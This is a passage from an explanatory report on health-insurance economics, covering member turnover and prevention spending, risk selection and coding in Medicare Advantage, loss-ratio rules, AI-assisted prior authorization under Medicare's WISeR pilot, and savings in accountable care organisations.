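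Prevention can even raise an insurer's costs. *The Importance of Preventive Medical Care for Managing Chronic Disease* (Boone, Celhay and colleagues, 2025) studies a programme of appointment reminders at 315 public clinics in Chile. Among patients with diabetes or high blood pressure, extra preventive visits led doctors to find heart problems earlier. Hospital admissions for these problems rose, while deaths in hospital fell. Patients benefited, but an insurer paying for both the visits and the admissions might well have lost money, at least at first. Hospital beds pose the same problem in MAFE-Health, where treating more people can save lives but raise the insurer's costs.

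### Members who leave before the savings arrive

Even when prevention saves more than it costs, the insurer that paid for it may not be the one that saves. Suppose a programme costs 300 per member and saves 100 a year for five years, starting a year later. The full saving is 500. If a fraction r of members stay each year, the insurer expects to receive

100 × (r + r² + r³ + r⁴ + r⁵)

because someone must have stayed for three years, for example, for the insurer to collect the third year's saving. If 80 per cent stay each year, this comes to 269 and the insurer declines. If 90 per cent stay, it comes to 369 and the insurer pays. The break-even point is about 83 per cent.

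In the sharing game's terms, the insurer's stake is 269/500, or 0.54, in the first case and 0.74 in the second. The threshold is 300/500, or 0.6, as in that game. The calculation ignores interest. If the insurer discounts future savings at 5 per cent a year, it needs about 88 per cent of members to stay.

Turnover also distorts the choice between programmes. Another programme might cost 300 and save 400, all in the year after the insurer pays. At 80 per cent retention, the insurer expects to save 320, so it would buy this programme while turning down the one that saves 500 over a longer period.

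Real turnover falls on both sides of the break-even point. Cebul, Rebitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Unhealthy Insurance Markets*, used a large regional insurer's records to compare "fully insured" employers, which pay an insurer to bear the cost of claims, with "self-insured" employers, which bear the cost themselves and hire an insurer to handle the paperwork. Fang, Frean and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Disenrollment and Reenrollment Within US Commercial Health Insurance Plans, 2006-2018*, followed three million members of Anthem, one of the largest US insurers. Meyers, Ryan and Trivedi (2023), in *Trends in Cumulative Disenrollment in the Medicare Advantage Program, 2011-2020*, measured older people's departures from Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private plans a fixed amount for each person they cover. *Enrollment in Dual-Eligible Special Needs Plans and Disenrollment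 Rates* covers people who qualify for both Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid, which is for people on low incomes. Some of them join plans that combine the two.

The last column below applies each turnover rate to the programme that costs 300, assuming that the same fraction of members leaves every year.

| Members | Source | Leave in a year | Expected saving |
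|---|---|---|---|
| One insurer's members on an exchange | Li | 47% | 108 |
| Fully insured employers | Cebul and colleagues | 31% | 188 |
| Medicare and Medicaid, standard plan | *Enrollment in Dual-Eligible Special Needs Plans* | 28.2% | 206 |
| Anthem | Fang and colleagues | 21.5% | 256 |
| Self-insured employers | Cebul and colleagues | 14% | 325 |
| Medicare Advantage, without Medicaid | Meyers and colleagues | 13.2% | 334 |
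| Medicare and Medicaid, fully integrated plan | *Enrollment in Dual-Eligible Special Needs Plans* | 8.1% | 391 |

The two Medicare sources exclude people who die or move to another county, so those plans keep somewhat fewer members than the table implies. A self-insured employer keeps the savings from prevention even if it hires a different insurer to do the paperwork, so staff turnover matters more than a change of insurer.

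About a third of the members who left Anthem returned within five years, and 47 per cent within ten. Only 25 per cent of members stayed for five years without a break, but 35 per cent were with the company at the end of five years when those who left and returned are included. Fang and colleagues conclude that insurers can benefit from investing in long-term health after all. But returning members would not be enough for the programme in the example. If members left at a steady rate and 35 per cent remained after five years, the insurer would receive about 278, still short of 300.

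The turnover rate also depends on whether it is counted by contract or by company. After five years, 48 per cent of Medicare Advantage members without Medicaid had left their original contract, but only 26 per cent of all members had left the company that owned it. A company that budgets for prevention centrally therefore has a much larger stake in it than the manager of a single contract. More recent evidence suggests a weaker incentive to invest in prevention. Balkan, Shroff and Meyers (2025), in *Medicare Advantage Rapid Disenrollment Trends*, found that the share of people who chose a new plan in the autumn and left it the next spring rose from 4 per cent in 2017 to 12.2 per cent in 2022.

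### Does turnover reduce prevention?

The arithmetic predicts that insurers will spend less on prevention when their members leave sooner. Herring (2010), in *Suboptimal provision of preventive healthcare due to expected enrollee turnover*, tested this with a US household survey. To avoid confusing cause and effect, Herring used turnover caused by job changes in each local market, and found that people used fewer preventive services where turnover was higher.

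Fang and Gavazza (2011), in *Dynamic Inefficiencies in an Employment-Based Health Insurance System*, studied workers and their employers instead of insurers, since most very large American firms insure themselves. They treat health as a skill that a worker takes to the next job. Suppose a little more health would raise a worker's output by 10, but would raise the wage that another employer would offer by only 6. The next employer keeps the difference. If q is the probability that worker and employer part, then together they value the extra health at

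6q + 10(1 − q)

which is 8.8 when q is 0.3. They will therefore turn down a treatment that costs 9, although its benefit is 10.

The data fit the prediction. Fang and Gavazza used workplace closures to isolate changes in job tenure unrelated to workers' health. They found that 10 per cent longer tenure raised yearly medical spending by 5 to 8 per cent. But among retired people, those whose longest job had lasted 10 per cent longer spent about 6.5 per cent less. In Britain, where employers don't normally pay for health care, workers with longer tenure were no more likely to see a doctor.

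They used these estimates to compare two people who each work for 45 years and live for 15 more, one of whom has much more stable jobs. The one in stable jobs spends about $500 more a year on health care while working and $4,160 less a year in retirement. That is an extra $22,500 followed by a saving of about $62,500, or $2.80 saved for every extra dollar spent. Most of the saving goes to Medicare, which had no part in the decision to spend the extra money.

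The ratio is very rough, as Fang and Gavazza acknowledge. It combines two surveys of different people, and it falls to $1.70 under another reasonable measure of how much job tenure varies. They also attribute the whole saving in retirement to earlier medical care, though a stable job could improve someone's health in other ways. The estimate for workers also depends heavily on the method. A simple comparison that doesn't use workplace closures links 10 per cent longer tenure to only 0.3 per cent more spending. Fang and Gavazza have good reasons to distrust that comparison, including errors in how people report their tenure, but the gap between the two estimates is large enough to leave the size of the effect in doubt.

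People change insurers not only when they change jobs, but also when their employer finds a cheaper insurer and switches its whole workforce. Cebul and colleagues argue that employers switch so often because health insurance is hard to compare. If every employer could easily find the best price, insurers would have to charge about the same, and there would be little reason to switch. In practice, prices for similar cover vary widely, and employers that are paying too much keep finding better offers.

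In this model, an insurer should keep spending on prevention until the last dollar saves only r dollars a year, where r is the interest rate. Instead it stops sooner, when the last dollar still saves r plus the rate at which the insurer loses customers. If the interest rate is 5 per cent and 31 per cent of members leave each year, the insurer rejects any investment that returns less than about 36 per cent a year. Insurers with high prices lose customers fastest, so they have the least reason to invest.

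Cebul and colleagues calculate from the spread of premiums at 5,261 workplaces in 1997 that these difficulties in searching cause 64 per cent of the turnover of employers at an average insurer. This would mean that the difficulties nearly triple turnover, but their abstract describes a 64 per cent increase, which is a much smaller effect. In either case, they deduce the loss of prevention from the model and did not measure it.

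Li measured how retention affects spending on prevention, using what insurers on the exchanges reported spending from 2017 to 2019. People tend to leave an exchange when they find a job that comes with insurance. Li therefore combined national hiring trends in each industry with each state's mix of industries to predict how many people would leave for reasons unrelated to the quality of their insurance. When retention rose by one percentage point, insurers spent $5.31 more per member on prevention, about 5 per cent of the average, and use of preventive services rose by 0.79 points.

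The estimate is quite uncertain, since the data are consistent with anything from about $0.70 to $10 per member. But Li also checked whether retention affects only care that reduces later bills, as it should if insurers are responding to future savings. Retention had no detectable effect on whether doctors followed good practice in treating sore throats, colds or back pain, which does little to reduce later bills.

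Turnover might also reduce preventive care by disrupting it. Politzer (2023), in *A Change of Plans*, found that Medicaid members who had to change plans because the state had dropped their insurer saw primary care doctors less often and used fewer prescription drugs, including drugs for chronic conditions. Disruption could explain part of the drop in use that Li observed, but it doesn't so easily explain why insurers also cut their spending.

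### Free riding on other insurers

When a member leaves, the savings that the insurer loses often go to a competitor. Suppose two insurers of equal size each lose a fifth of their remaining original members every year, and everyone who leaves one joins the other permanently. If only one insurer runs the programme that costs 300, it collects 269 of the savings and loses 31 overall, while its rival collects the remaining 231 without spending anything. So neither runs it, although each would gain 200 if both did. This is the same kind of social dilemma as the sharing game with a stake of 0.5. Li similarly describes insurers' spending on prevention as a prisoner's dilemma in which each can underinvest and attract healthy customers from the others.

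Insurers that never lost a member could still free ride if they used the same doctors. Glazer and McGuire (2002), in *Multiple Payers, Commonality and Free-Riding in Health Care*, start from the fact that a doctor generally gives similar care to patients with different insurers. Suppose a clinic could install a system that reminds diabetic patients to come in for tests. It would cost 60 and save the patients' insurers 100 in total. An insurer that covers 30 per cent of the patients would save only 30, even if it never lost any of them, so it wouldn't pay for the system alone.

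Frandsen, Powell and Rebitzer (2019), in *Sticking Points*, add that insurers may stay with poor contracts even when they would all prefer better ones. If a clinic will reorganise its care only when several insurers reward it for doing so, a reward from just one of them is wasted. This is closer to a stag hunt than to the sharing game, and the remedy is different. A very large payer such as Medicare can make it worthwhile for the others to join by moving first, for example by letting doctors keep part of what they save. Both papers are theoretical. Li's estimates can't show how much this kind of free riding matters, because the model treats an insurer and its doctors as a single decision-maker.

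### Fewer insurers, or one rule for all of them

If competition leads insurers to spend too little on prevention, one remedy is to reduce competition. Li modelled the Utah exchange and simulated replacing two competing insurers with one. Yearly spending on prevention would roughly triple, from $106 to more than $300 per member, and average medical costs would fall by between $167 and $406 per person. But the insurer would also use its new freedom to raise prices. Depending on the type of company, premiums could fall by 3 per cent or rise by 26 per cent, and customers could end up anywhere from $48 better off to $70 worse off. The lone insurer in MAFE-Health had the same power over its customers and charged close to the maximum. Even a monopolist would still spend too little on prevention, because it would lose its members to Medicare when they grew old.

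Automatically renewing everyone's policy doesn't work well either. In Li's simulation, it gave insurers more reason to invest in prevention, but it also let them charge more. Enough people dropped their insurance in response that average medical costs went up.

Requiring insurers to spend a minimum amount on prevention did much better. With a minimum of up to $190 per member, medical costs and premiums fell and insurers' profits rose. Each insurer spends more than it would choose to, but it also receives healthier customers from its rivals, which must meet the same minimum. A minimum of $500 was best for customers. These figures come from a model of one small market, and a real regulator would have to ensure that the money went on care that worked. A law requiring insurers to fund programmes like the one in Illinois, for example, would mostly raise premiums.

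Graves lists several other remedies, including longer insurance contracts and a prevention benefit for everyone, paid for by Medicare. The second is attractive because Medicare would also receive much of the saving, since it pays for people's care in old age, when many preventable illnesses appear.

Insurance can also give members a stake in prevention. An ordinary policy fixes the premium in advance, so someone who has an unpleasant screening test bears the discomfort while the insurer gets most of the saving. *Prevention in Health Insurance* (Barigozzi, Bourlès and colleagues, 2014) analyses policies in which members divide the year's actual costs among themselves, as some mutual insurers arrange. If a test saves 100 in a pool of ten people, each member's premium falls by 10. That is a small return for the person tested, but people who expect to remain in the pool together for years can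 agree that everyone will be tested, and stop cooperating if someone skips the test. As with Hume's neighbours and their meadow, this gets harder as the group grows. A larger pool spreads the cost of illness more evenly, so in the model its members become steadily better off as it expands, until it reaches the size at which the agreement collapses and their welfare suddenly drops.

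## How insurers can profit without better health

An insurer that wants lower bills can help its members stay well, but it can also recruit people who are already healthy. Suppose it receives 5,000 a year for each member and a healthy member costs 2,000. If it wins one healthy person from a rival that is paid the same amount, 3,000 in annual profit moves from the rival to the insurer, and the population is no healthier. An insurer may also collect more for its existing members or refuse to pay for some of their care.

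### Recruiting people who cost less than the payment

Economists call the first of these methods risk selection, and they have studied it most closely in Medicare Advantage. The program's private plans must accept every applicant in their area on the same terms, but they choose where to advertise, which doctors to include and what extras to offer. Gym discounts, for example, can help prevent illness, but they can also attract healthier members, since they appeal mainly to people who already exercise.

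Medicare used to pay private plans a fixed amount for each member, based mostly on characteristics such as age, sex and county, which explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in people's medical spending. People who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan had cost 20 to 37 per cent less than apparently similar people who stayed. In 2004, Medicare therefore began to phase in a formula that also uses each person's diagnoses from the previous year. This method, called risk adjustment, is meant to remove plans' reason to avoid sick people. The formula gives each member a risk score, which averages 1 across the population, and Medicare pays the plan a local base rate multiplied by that score. If the base rate is $10,000, the plan receives $20,000 for a member with a score of 2.

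Brown, Duggan and colleagues, in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, argue that risk adjustment can also give plans a new group to pursue. Healthy people cost roughly the same, but the costs of people with a serious diagnosis vary enormously, and a plan gains if it can enroll the cheaper ones. In their example, a third of the population is healthy, a third has cancer in remission and a third is having chemotherapy. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two cancer groups, so it pays their average cost for a patient in either group.

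| | Healthy | Cancer in remission | Cancer with chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Cost of recruiting this group | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Payment before risk adjustment | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Profit before | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| Payment after risk adjustment | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Profit after | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

Before risk adjustment, the plan recruits healthy people, and the government overpays by 3 for each. Afterwards, the plan recruits people in remission, and the government overpays by 3.5 for each. The plan's profit falls because these people are harder to find. Whether risk adjustment reduces the overpayment depends on how widely costs vary within a diagnosis. If the two cancer groups cost 7 and 12 instead, the overpayment after risk adjustment is 2.5, which is less than the 3 before it.

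To test this, Brown and colleagues used a survey linked to Medicare records from 1994 to 2006. They compared people who had just moved to a private plan with people who stayed in traditional Medicare, before and after the new formula. Before the change, the people who moved had cost Medicare $2,847 a year less than those who stayed, and this difference did not change significantly afterward. But the people who moved looked sicker on paper after the change, because their risk scores rose, closing about a third of the gap in scores between the two groups. Relative to the earlier period, they cost over $1,200 less than their scores predicted.

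Enrollment among cancer patients suggests that the plans were responding to the formula. The formula put breast, prostate and colorectal cancer in a single category, although breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer. After 2003, women in this category became more likely to join a private plan, but men did not.

Brown and colleagues found no evidence that risk adjustment reduced overpayments. Using death rates as a stand-in for costs, they estimated that selection added $317 a year per member to overpayments, but their estimates of the total are rough. Selection can also happen without insurers intending it. Members in poor health were less satisfied with private plans and more likely to leave them, perhaps because they disliked the restricted choice of doctors.

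### Recording more diagnoses

When payment depends on diagnoses, a plan can also raise its income by recording more of them. To separate this from selection, Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, looked at the average risk score of everyone in a county, whether in a private plan or traditional Medicare. That average stays the same if private plans only draw high-scoring people away from traditional Medicare, but it rises with private enrolment if the plans record more diagnoses for a given person. Geruso and Layton found that people in private plans had risk scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare.

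A Medicare Advantage plan can receive more money for a member by recording another diagnosis, even if it doesn't treat the condition. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) gives the example of a plan that receives $12,000 a year for an average member. If the plan searches the medical records of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, it receives nearly $2,000 more a year for him. Plans also collect diagnoses by questionnaire, and some use AI to search the records. According to KFF, record searches raise the payments for about one in six members.

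The extra diagnoses may well be accurate. Doctors in traditional Medicare are paid for each service, so they have less reason to write down every condition a patient has. Medicare sets the payment for each diagnosis based on the spending of people in traditional Medicare, so a plan that records conditions more thoroughly will be overpaid even if every one of them is real.

The latest official estimates come from *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. The report projects that Medicare will spend $76 billion (14 per cent) more on private plans' members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. Selection adds $57 billion and more intensive coding adds $22 billion, while other differences reduce the total by about $3 billion. MedPAC's definition of selection includes people's own reasons for choosing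 a plan, so the $57 billion does not measure deliberate recruitment.

Plans spend part of these sums on extra benefits such as dental care, so not all of the money is profit. But the higher payments raise the premiums of everyone on Medicare by about $175 a year, including people who stayed in the traditional programme and get none of the extras. *MedPAC June 2026 Report to Congress Detailed Summary* (2026) puts the private plans' medical spending 15 to 18 per cent below what traditional Medicare would have spent, but taxpayers don't receive the saving.

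The industry disputes the coding estimate. MedPAC projects that risk scores in private plans will be 10 per cent too high in 2026, and still about 4 per cent too high after the standard 5.9 per cent reduction required by law. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for the private plans, Buck (2026) cites an estimate of only 1.5 to 2 per cent. That estimate comes from officials at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. However, as KFF explains, the officials calculated what a new version of the formula would have done in 2022. Coding tends to intensify every year, so an excess of 2 per cent in 2022 could easily have become 4 per cent by 2026.

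*CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity* (2025), from the insurers' trade association AHIP, argues that CMS implicitly rejected MedPAC's figures when it kept the reduction at the legal minimum. That decision is weak evidence, because CMS has never set the reduction higher.

The new formula, which CMS phased in between 2024 and 2026, is the main reason MedPAC's estimate of the total overpayment fell from 20 per cent in 2025 to 14 per cent in 2026. From 2027, CMS will also ignore diagnoses that a plan finds in a patient's records but can't link to a medical visit. But these made up only a third of the diagnoses that plans added from records in 2022, and a plan can respond by linking more of them to visits.

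A standard reduction also applies equally to companies that code very differently. In 2024, eight organisations had risk scores more than 20 per cent above the level in traditional Medicare, while 16 per cent of members were in plans whose scores exceeded that level by less than the reduction. A plan that codes less intensively has less money for the extras that attract members. The MedPAC commissioner Scott Sarran said that this creates "irresistible incentives to play the game", according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Persist*.

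Risk adjustment can also weaken the incentive to prevent illness. Suppose diabetes adds 3,000 a year to a member's medical costs and, from the second year, to the payment the plan receives. A programme that delays the disease by five years saves the plan 15,000 in care, but the plan forgoes 12,000 in extra payments. It therefore gains only 3,000 before paying for the programme, and would turn down one that cost 4,000 even if the member were certain to stay. The plan can still profit by treating a diabetic member for less than the formula's estimate, for example by avoiding emergency admissions. But a formula that better discourages selection also reduces what the plan gains from preventing the disease.

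### When the rules reward higher costs

Since 2011, US law has required commercial insurers to spend a minimum share of their premiums on medical care. The minimum is 80 per cent for plans sold to individuals and small employers, and 85 per cent for plans sold to large employers. An insurer that spends less must refund the difference to its customers. For example, if the minimum is 80 per cent and an insurer collects $100 and spends $79 on claims, it must refund $1.

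The rule limits profit as a share of premiums, so an insurer may gain nothing from savings. Suppose an insurer collects 100, spends 80 on claims and keeps 20 for administration and profit. If it prevents enough illness to cut claims to 70, it must refund 10 and still keeps only 20. Some spending on health programmes counts towards the minimum, so the insurer might not lose money by running one, but it gets none of the savings. If claims instead rise to 88 and the insurer can raise its premiums to 110, it keeps 22. Competitors may prevent it from charging that much, but an insurer at the limit has little reason to hold down costs.

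Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, used financial reports from 2005 to 2013 to measure how insurers responded to the rule. They compared insurers whose average spending on care had been below the minimum with insurers that already complied or were exempt. In the market for people who buy their own insurance, those below the minimum had been spending about 71 per cent of premiums on care. They could comply by charging less or by paying out more.

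They mostly paid out more in claims. Relative to the other insurers and to earlier trends, their claims rose by 6.8 per cent on average, with the increase growing from 4.8 per cent in 2011 to about 11 per cent in 2013. Premiums showed no lasting change. In the employer market, where most insurers were already close to the minimum, claims rose by 2 per cent, though that estimate is imprecise.

The higher claims may have done customers some good. They could reflect more treatment, higher prices for the same treatment, or insurers covering costs that patients used to pay themselves. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase probably lowered patients' own costs, so Cicala and colleagues make no claim about whether the rule left people better or worse off overall. But the law was meant to bring premiums down, and the insurers complied by raising claims instead.

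### Refusing to pay

An insurer can reduce its bills more directly by refusing claims. Many insurers require prior authorization, which means that a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving certain treatments. This can benefit patients, because a doctor who is paid for each procedure has a financial reason to do too many. A patient who avoids a useless back operation is spared its risks and cost, so in that case the interests of insurer and patient overlap. But the insurer saves just as much money by refusing a useful operation.

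Insurers now use software in these decisions. In a federal lawsuit in Minnesota, families of Medicare Advantage members allege that UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short the members' care in nursing facilities. The company says it uses the tool to help plan care, not to decide coverage. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let the families argue that the company had broken its contracts with members.

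Hospitals have responded with software that drafts authorization requests and appeals. Suppose a hospital and an insurer can each spend 200 on a system that would shift 500 of disputed payments in its favour. If only the insurer buys one, it gains 300 and the hospital loses 500. The hospital therefore buys one too, the two systems cancel out, and each side is 200 worse off than if neither had bought one. This is a social dilemma. Patients gain from the spending only if the software also makes decisions faster or more accurate.

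The US government is also testing this kind of review in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required approval in advance. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run through 2031. Private companies use AI and similar tools to review more than a dozen kinds of procedure, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's auditors, explains that a doctor can either ask for approval first or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. If the company refuses, Medicare denies the claim, and the doctor or patient can appeal.

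Medicare pays its usual contractors for the cost of reviews, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending they prevent. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes several safeguards. A human clinician must review every refusal, companies with poor quality scores receive less, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal.

The appeal rule would not be enough by itself. Suppose a company keeps a tenth of the savings, so refusing a $1,000 injection earns it $100. If the patient appeals and wins, the company loses the $100 but is no worse off than if it had approved the injection. Wrongful refusals would still be profitable on average unless every one were overturned. If patients overturn one in five, the penalty for each successful appeal would have to be $400, in addition to the lost $100, to cancel the profit. The reductions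 for poor quality could serve as this penalty if they are large enough.

WISeR quickly reduced the use of the procedures it covers. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett of its first six months. Compared with other states, steroid injections in the spine fell by about 15 per cent in the six pilot states and the other targeted services by about 20 per cent, while the use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly. Levin-Scherz, a doctor, considers all of the targeted procedures low-value care, though some patients might benefit from them. The reduction was a success if the refusals mostly fell on patients who would not have benefited, but we can't tell whether they did from the number of procedures, which would have fallen just as much if the companies had refused the wrong patients.

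Officials say the pilot reduces waste and fraud without changing what Medicare covers. CMS cites an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is wasted. But Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, reports that about 1,000 pages of government records describe widespread delays and refusals under the pilot, and reports of harm to patients. Cohen works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued to obtain the records.

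A later release included warnings from CMS to four of the six companies. As Hanson recounts, the New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three days. CMS told the Washington company that its "denial patterns" raised questions. A survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks to be approved.

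The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start, and one said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical decisions. The letters don't show that anyone missed needed care. But a company paid for averted spending also has less reason to hurry if some patients give up while they wait. CMS has been somewhat careful about which services it includes. In April 2026 it postponed two planned services, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

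### The cheapest route to the gain

The WISeR companies have no stake in patients' health, but even an insurer with a large stake may prefer refusing claims to preventing illness. Suppose a prevention programme costs 600 and is certain to prevent a hospital bill of 1,000 in the same year. An insurer that has to pay the bill gains 400 from the programme. Now suppose it can review the bill for 50 and has an even chance of avoiding payment. Its expected cost without the programme is then 550, so it no longer wants to spend 600 on prevention, even though the programme would benefit the patient just as much as before.

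Overlapping interests therefore support cooperation only if improving the shared outcome is the easiest way for the agent to gain. This condition matters less when pursuing one gain doesn't interfere with another. An insurer that advertises to healthy people can still profit from helping its members with asthma take their medication. But an insurer with a limited budget has to choose, and some of the alternatives make prevention less profitable. An insurer keeps less of the money that prevention would save if it can refuse to pay for treatment or collect a higher payment for a sick member, or if it must refund its savings.

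A larger stake in members' future health can also make it more attractive to profit without improving that health. An insurer that keeps members for longer has more time to collect the savings from prevention, but it also gains more from recruiting people who are already healthy. Someone who costs 500 a year less than the insurer is paid to cover them is worth 500 to an insurer that keeps them for one year and 2,500 to one that keeps them for five. If recruiting that person costs 1,000, only the second insurer would profit from doing so.

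## Contracts that give hospitals a share of the payer's savings

An insurer saves money when its members stay well, but a hospital that charges for each treatment loses income and still has to pay for its building and most of its staff. If the hospital employs a nurse who phones heart patients every week and catches problems early, it pays the nurse's salary and loses income from admissions, while the insurer keeps the savings. Some payers try to remove this conflict with contracts that promise the hospital a share of whatever they save, much as some researchers give each artificial agent part of the other agents' rewards.

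The hospital's share has to be large enough to replace its lost income. Suppose an avoided admission saves the payer 10,000 and costs the hospital 4,000 in lost margin, which is the price of the admission minus the costs the hospital no longer has. A 50 per cent share gives the hospital 5,000 and leaves it 1,000 ahead, while a 30 per cent share gives it 3,000 and leaves it 1,000 behind. The hospital breaks even at 40 per cent, which is the ratio of cost to benefit, as in the sharing game. The payer gains at any share below 100 per cent, so both sides gain at any share between 40 and 100 per cent.

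If the nurse costs 500 for each admission avoided, a group of doctors who own no hospital beds needs only 5 per cent of the saving, while the hospital needs 45 per cent. The share a hospital needs also depends on how full it is. A hospital with a waiting list can give the bed to another patient and may lose nothing, but one with half-empty wards might lose 7,000 per avoided admission and would need 70 per cent even before paying the nurse.

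### How the Medicare Shared Savings Program works

The Medicare Shared Savings Program, which began in 2012, is the largest arrangement of this kind in the United States. Doctors, hospitals and other providers form an accountable care organisation (ACO), which takes responsibility for the cost and quality of care for a group of patients in traditional Medicare. CMS's *Shared Savings Program Fast Facts* (2026) counts 511 ACOs with 12.6 million patients. Medicare settles accounts with each ACO after the end of the year, but it continues to pay the doctors and hospitals for each service, so a hospital in an ACO still earns money from every admission.

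Medicare first assigns each patient to the ACO whose practices provided more of the patient's primary care than any other ACO or practice (McWilliams, Hatfield and colleagues, *Spending Reductions in the Medicare Shared Savings Program*, 2019). Patients don't have to sign up, and they can still see any doctor who accepts Medicare. According to CMS's *Shared Savings Program Fast Facts* (2025), 30 per cent of ACOs had chosen to receive a fixed list of patients in advance. The others received a provisional list that Medicare later revised, so they could not be certain whose bills would count.

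Medicare then sets a spending target, called the benchmark. In the original programme, the benchmark was the average spending on the ACO's patients in the years before the ACO joined, increased in line with national spending. Medicare lowered it if the patients' recorded health improved but did not raise it if their recorded health worsened, so an ACO could not profit from recording extra diagnoses the way a Medicare Advantage plan can.

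If spending is far enough below the benchmark, the ACO receives a share of the difference. Under the original standard contract, the share was 50 per cent, and an ACO that overspent owed nothing. For example, an ACO with 10,000 patients, a benchmark of $12,000 each and actual spending of $11,500 would have saved $5 million and received up to $2.5 million. In 2018, 82 per cent of ACOs still had this one-sided contract, according to *Association of Pathways to Success Launch With Quality*. A reform called Pathways to Success then required them to move to two-sided contracts, under which they also owe part of any overspending. By 2026, 76 per cent of ACOs had two-sided contracts. Most of these were in the ENHANCED track, which carries the greatest risk and lets an ACO keep up to 75 per cent of its savings.

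The ACO must also meet quality standards, which are meant to stop it from saving money by neglecting patients. For example, Medicare checks how many patients have their blood pressure under control and how many have been screened for depression. According to CMS's *Updated Performance Year 2024 Financial and Quality Results* (2025), 71 per cent of ACO patients with high blood pressure had it under control, compared with 68 per cent in similar physician groups. ACOs volunteer for the programme, so they may have been better than other groups before they joined. Every ACO met Medicare's requirements for reporting on quality in 2025, according to The Priority Review's *Medicare Shared Savings Program saved more than $2.5 billion in 2025* (2026), but meeting them doesn't show that the care was good.

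### Doctors' groups save more than hospitals' groups

If lost income matters, ACOs run by doctors should save more than ACOs that include hospitals, even under the same contract. McWilliams, Hatfield and colleagues (2018), in *Medicare Spending after 3 Years of the Medicare Shared Savings Program*, tested this with Medicare claims from 2009 to 2015, comparing the change in spending on ACO patients with the change for other patients in the same area. For example, if spending rose by $300 per ACO patient and $500 per neighbouring patient, they would count a saving of $200. The table shows their estimates for 2015, before subtracting the bonuses that Medicare paid to ACOs.

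| Year the ACO joined | Change per patient, physician groups | Change per patient, groups with hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | −$474 | −$169 |
| 2013 | −$342 | −$18 |
| 2014 | −$156 | +$88 |

The last two figures for groups with hospitals are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The physician groups saved Medicare $256 million in 2015, after subtracting their bonuses. The bonuses to groups with hospitals cancelled out those groups' small savings.

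The official figures show a similar gap a decade later. CMS classes an ACO as "low revenue" if its members receive a small part of what Medicare spends on their patients, and as "high revenue" otherwise. Doctors or community clinics usually lead low-revenue ACOs, while hospitals usually lead high-revenue ones. In 2024, Medicare's net saving was $319 per patient in low-revenue ACOs and $180 in high-revenue ones.

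This is what we would expect from the threshold, but other differences between the groups could also explain it. Primary care doctors may be better placed to keep people out of hospital. CMS also reports a net saving of $403 per patient in ACOs made up mostly of primary care clinicians, compared with $224 in ACOs with fewer of them. To isolate the effect of lost income, researchers would need to change what hospitals earn from admissions while leaving the ACOs otherwise the same.

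The groups with hospitals that joined in 2012 did save some money. A hospital doesn't lose income on every saving, and its threshold can be close to zero for services that other providers sell. If it sends a patient home with a visiting nurse instead of to an independent nursing facility, the facility loses the income and the hospital shares the saving. Under such a contract, a hospital may therefore start reducing other providers' bills well before it reduces its own.

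A share that looks generous for the whole ACO can also be small for each practice. Suppose 50 practices divide the ACO's bonus equally, and one of them spends $500 to prevent an admission that would have cost Medicare $10,000. At a 50 per cent share, the ACO receives $5,000, but the practice gets only $100. The ACO can solve this by paying each practice for its own results, but a practice may have so few patients that luck largely determines those results.

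### How much Medicare saves

The latest official results are the best so far. Spending in 2025 was $7.4 billion below the benchmarks, and Medicare kept $2.5 billion of this (LaPointe, 2026, *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth*). The ACOs received the other $4.9 billion, and 80 per cent of them earned a payment.

These figures measure savings against a benchmark, which is a prediction of what the patients would have cost. If the prediction is too high, an ACO can earn a bonus without changing anything. The error was large in 2020, because Medicare had set the benchmarks before people across the country put off medical care during the pandemic. *Changes in spending, utilization, and quality of care* (Yan, Shashoua and Figueroa, 2022) reports that the ACOs returned a then-record $1.9 billion, or $190 per patient, to Medicare that year. Much of that drop in spending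 would have happened without ACOs.

Researchers instead estimate what the patients would have cost without the programme from the costs of similar patients outside it. *Budgetary Impact of the Medicare Shared Savings Program on Traditional Medicare* (Khullar, Schpero and colleagues, 2026) applied such estimates to every year from 2012 to 2023 and subtracted Medicare's payments to ACOs. It put the net saving in 2020 at between $0 and $105 per patient. Its figures for 2023 can be compared with the official ones, which CMS published with the 2024 results.

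| Per patient in 2023 | Official | Khullar and colleagues, main estimate | Khullar and colleagues, conservative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in spending | $515 | $456 | $318 |
| Payments to ACOs | $308 | $301 | $301 |
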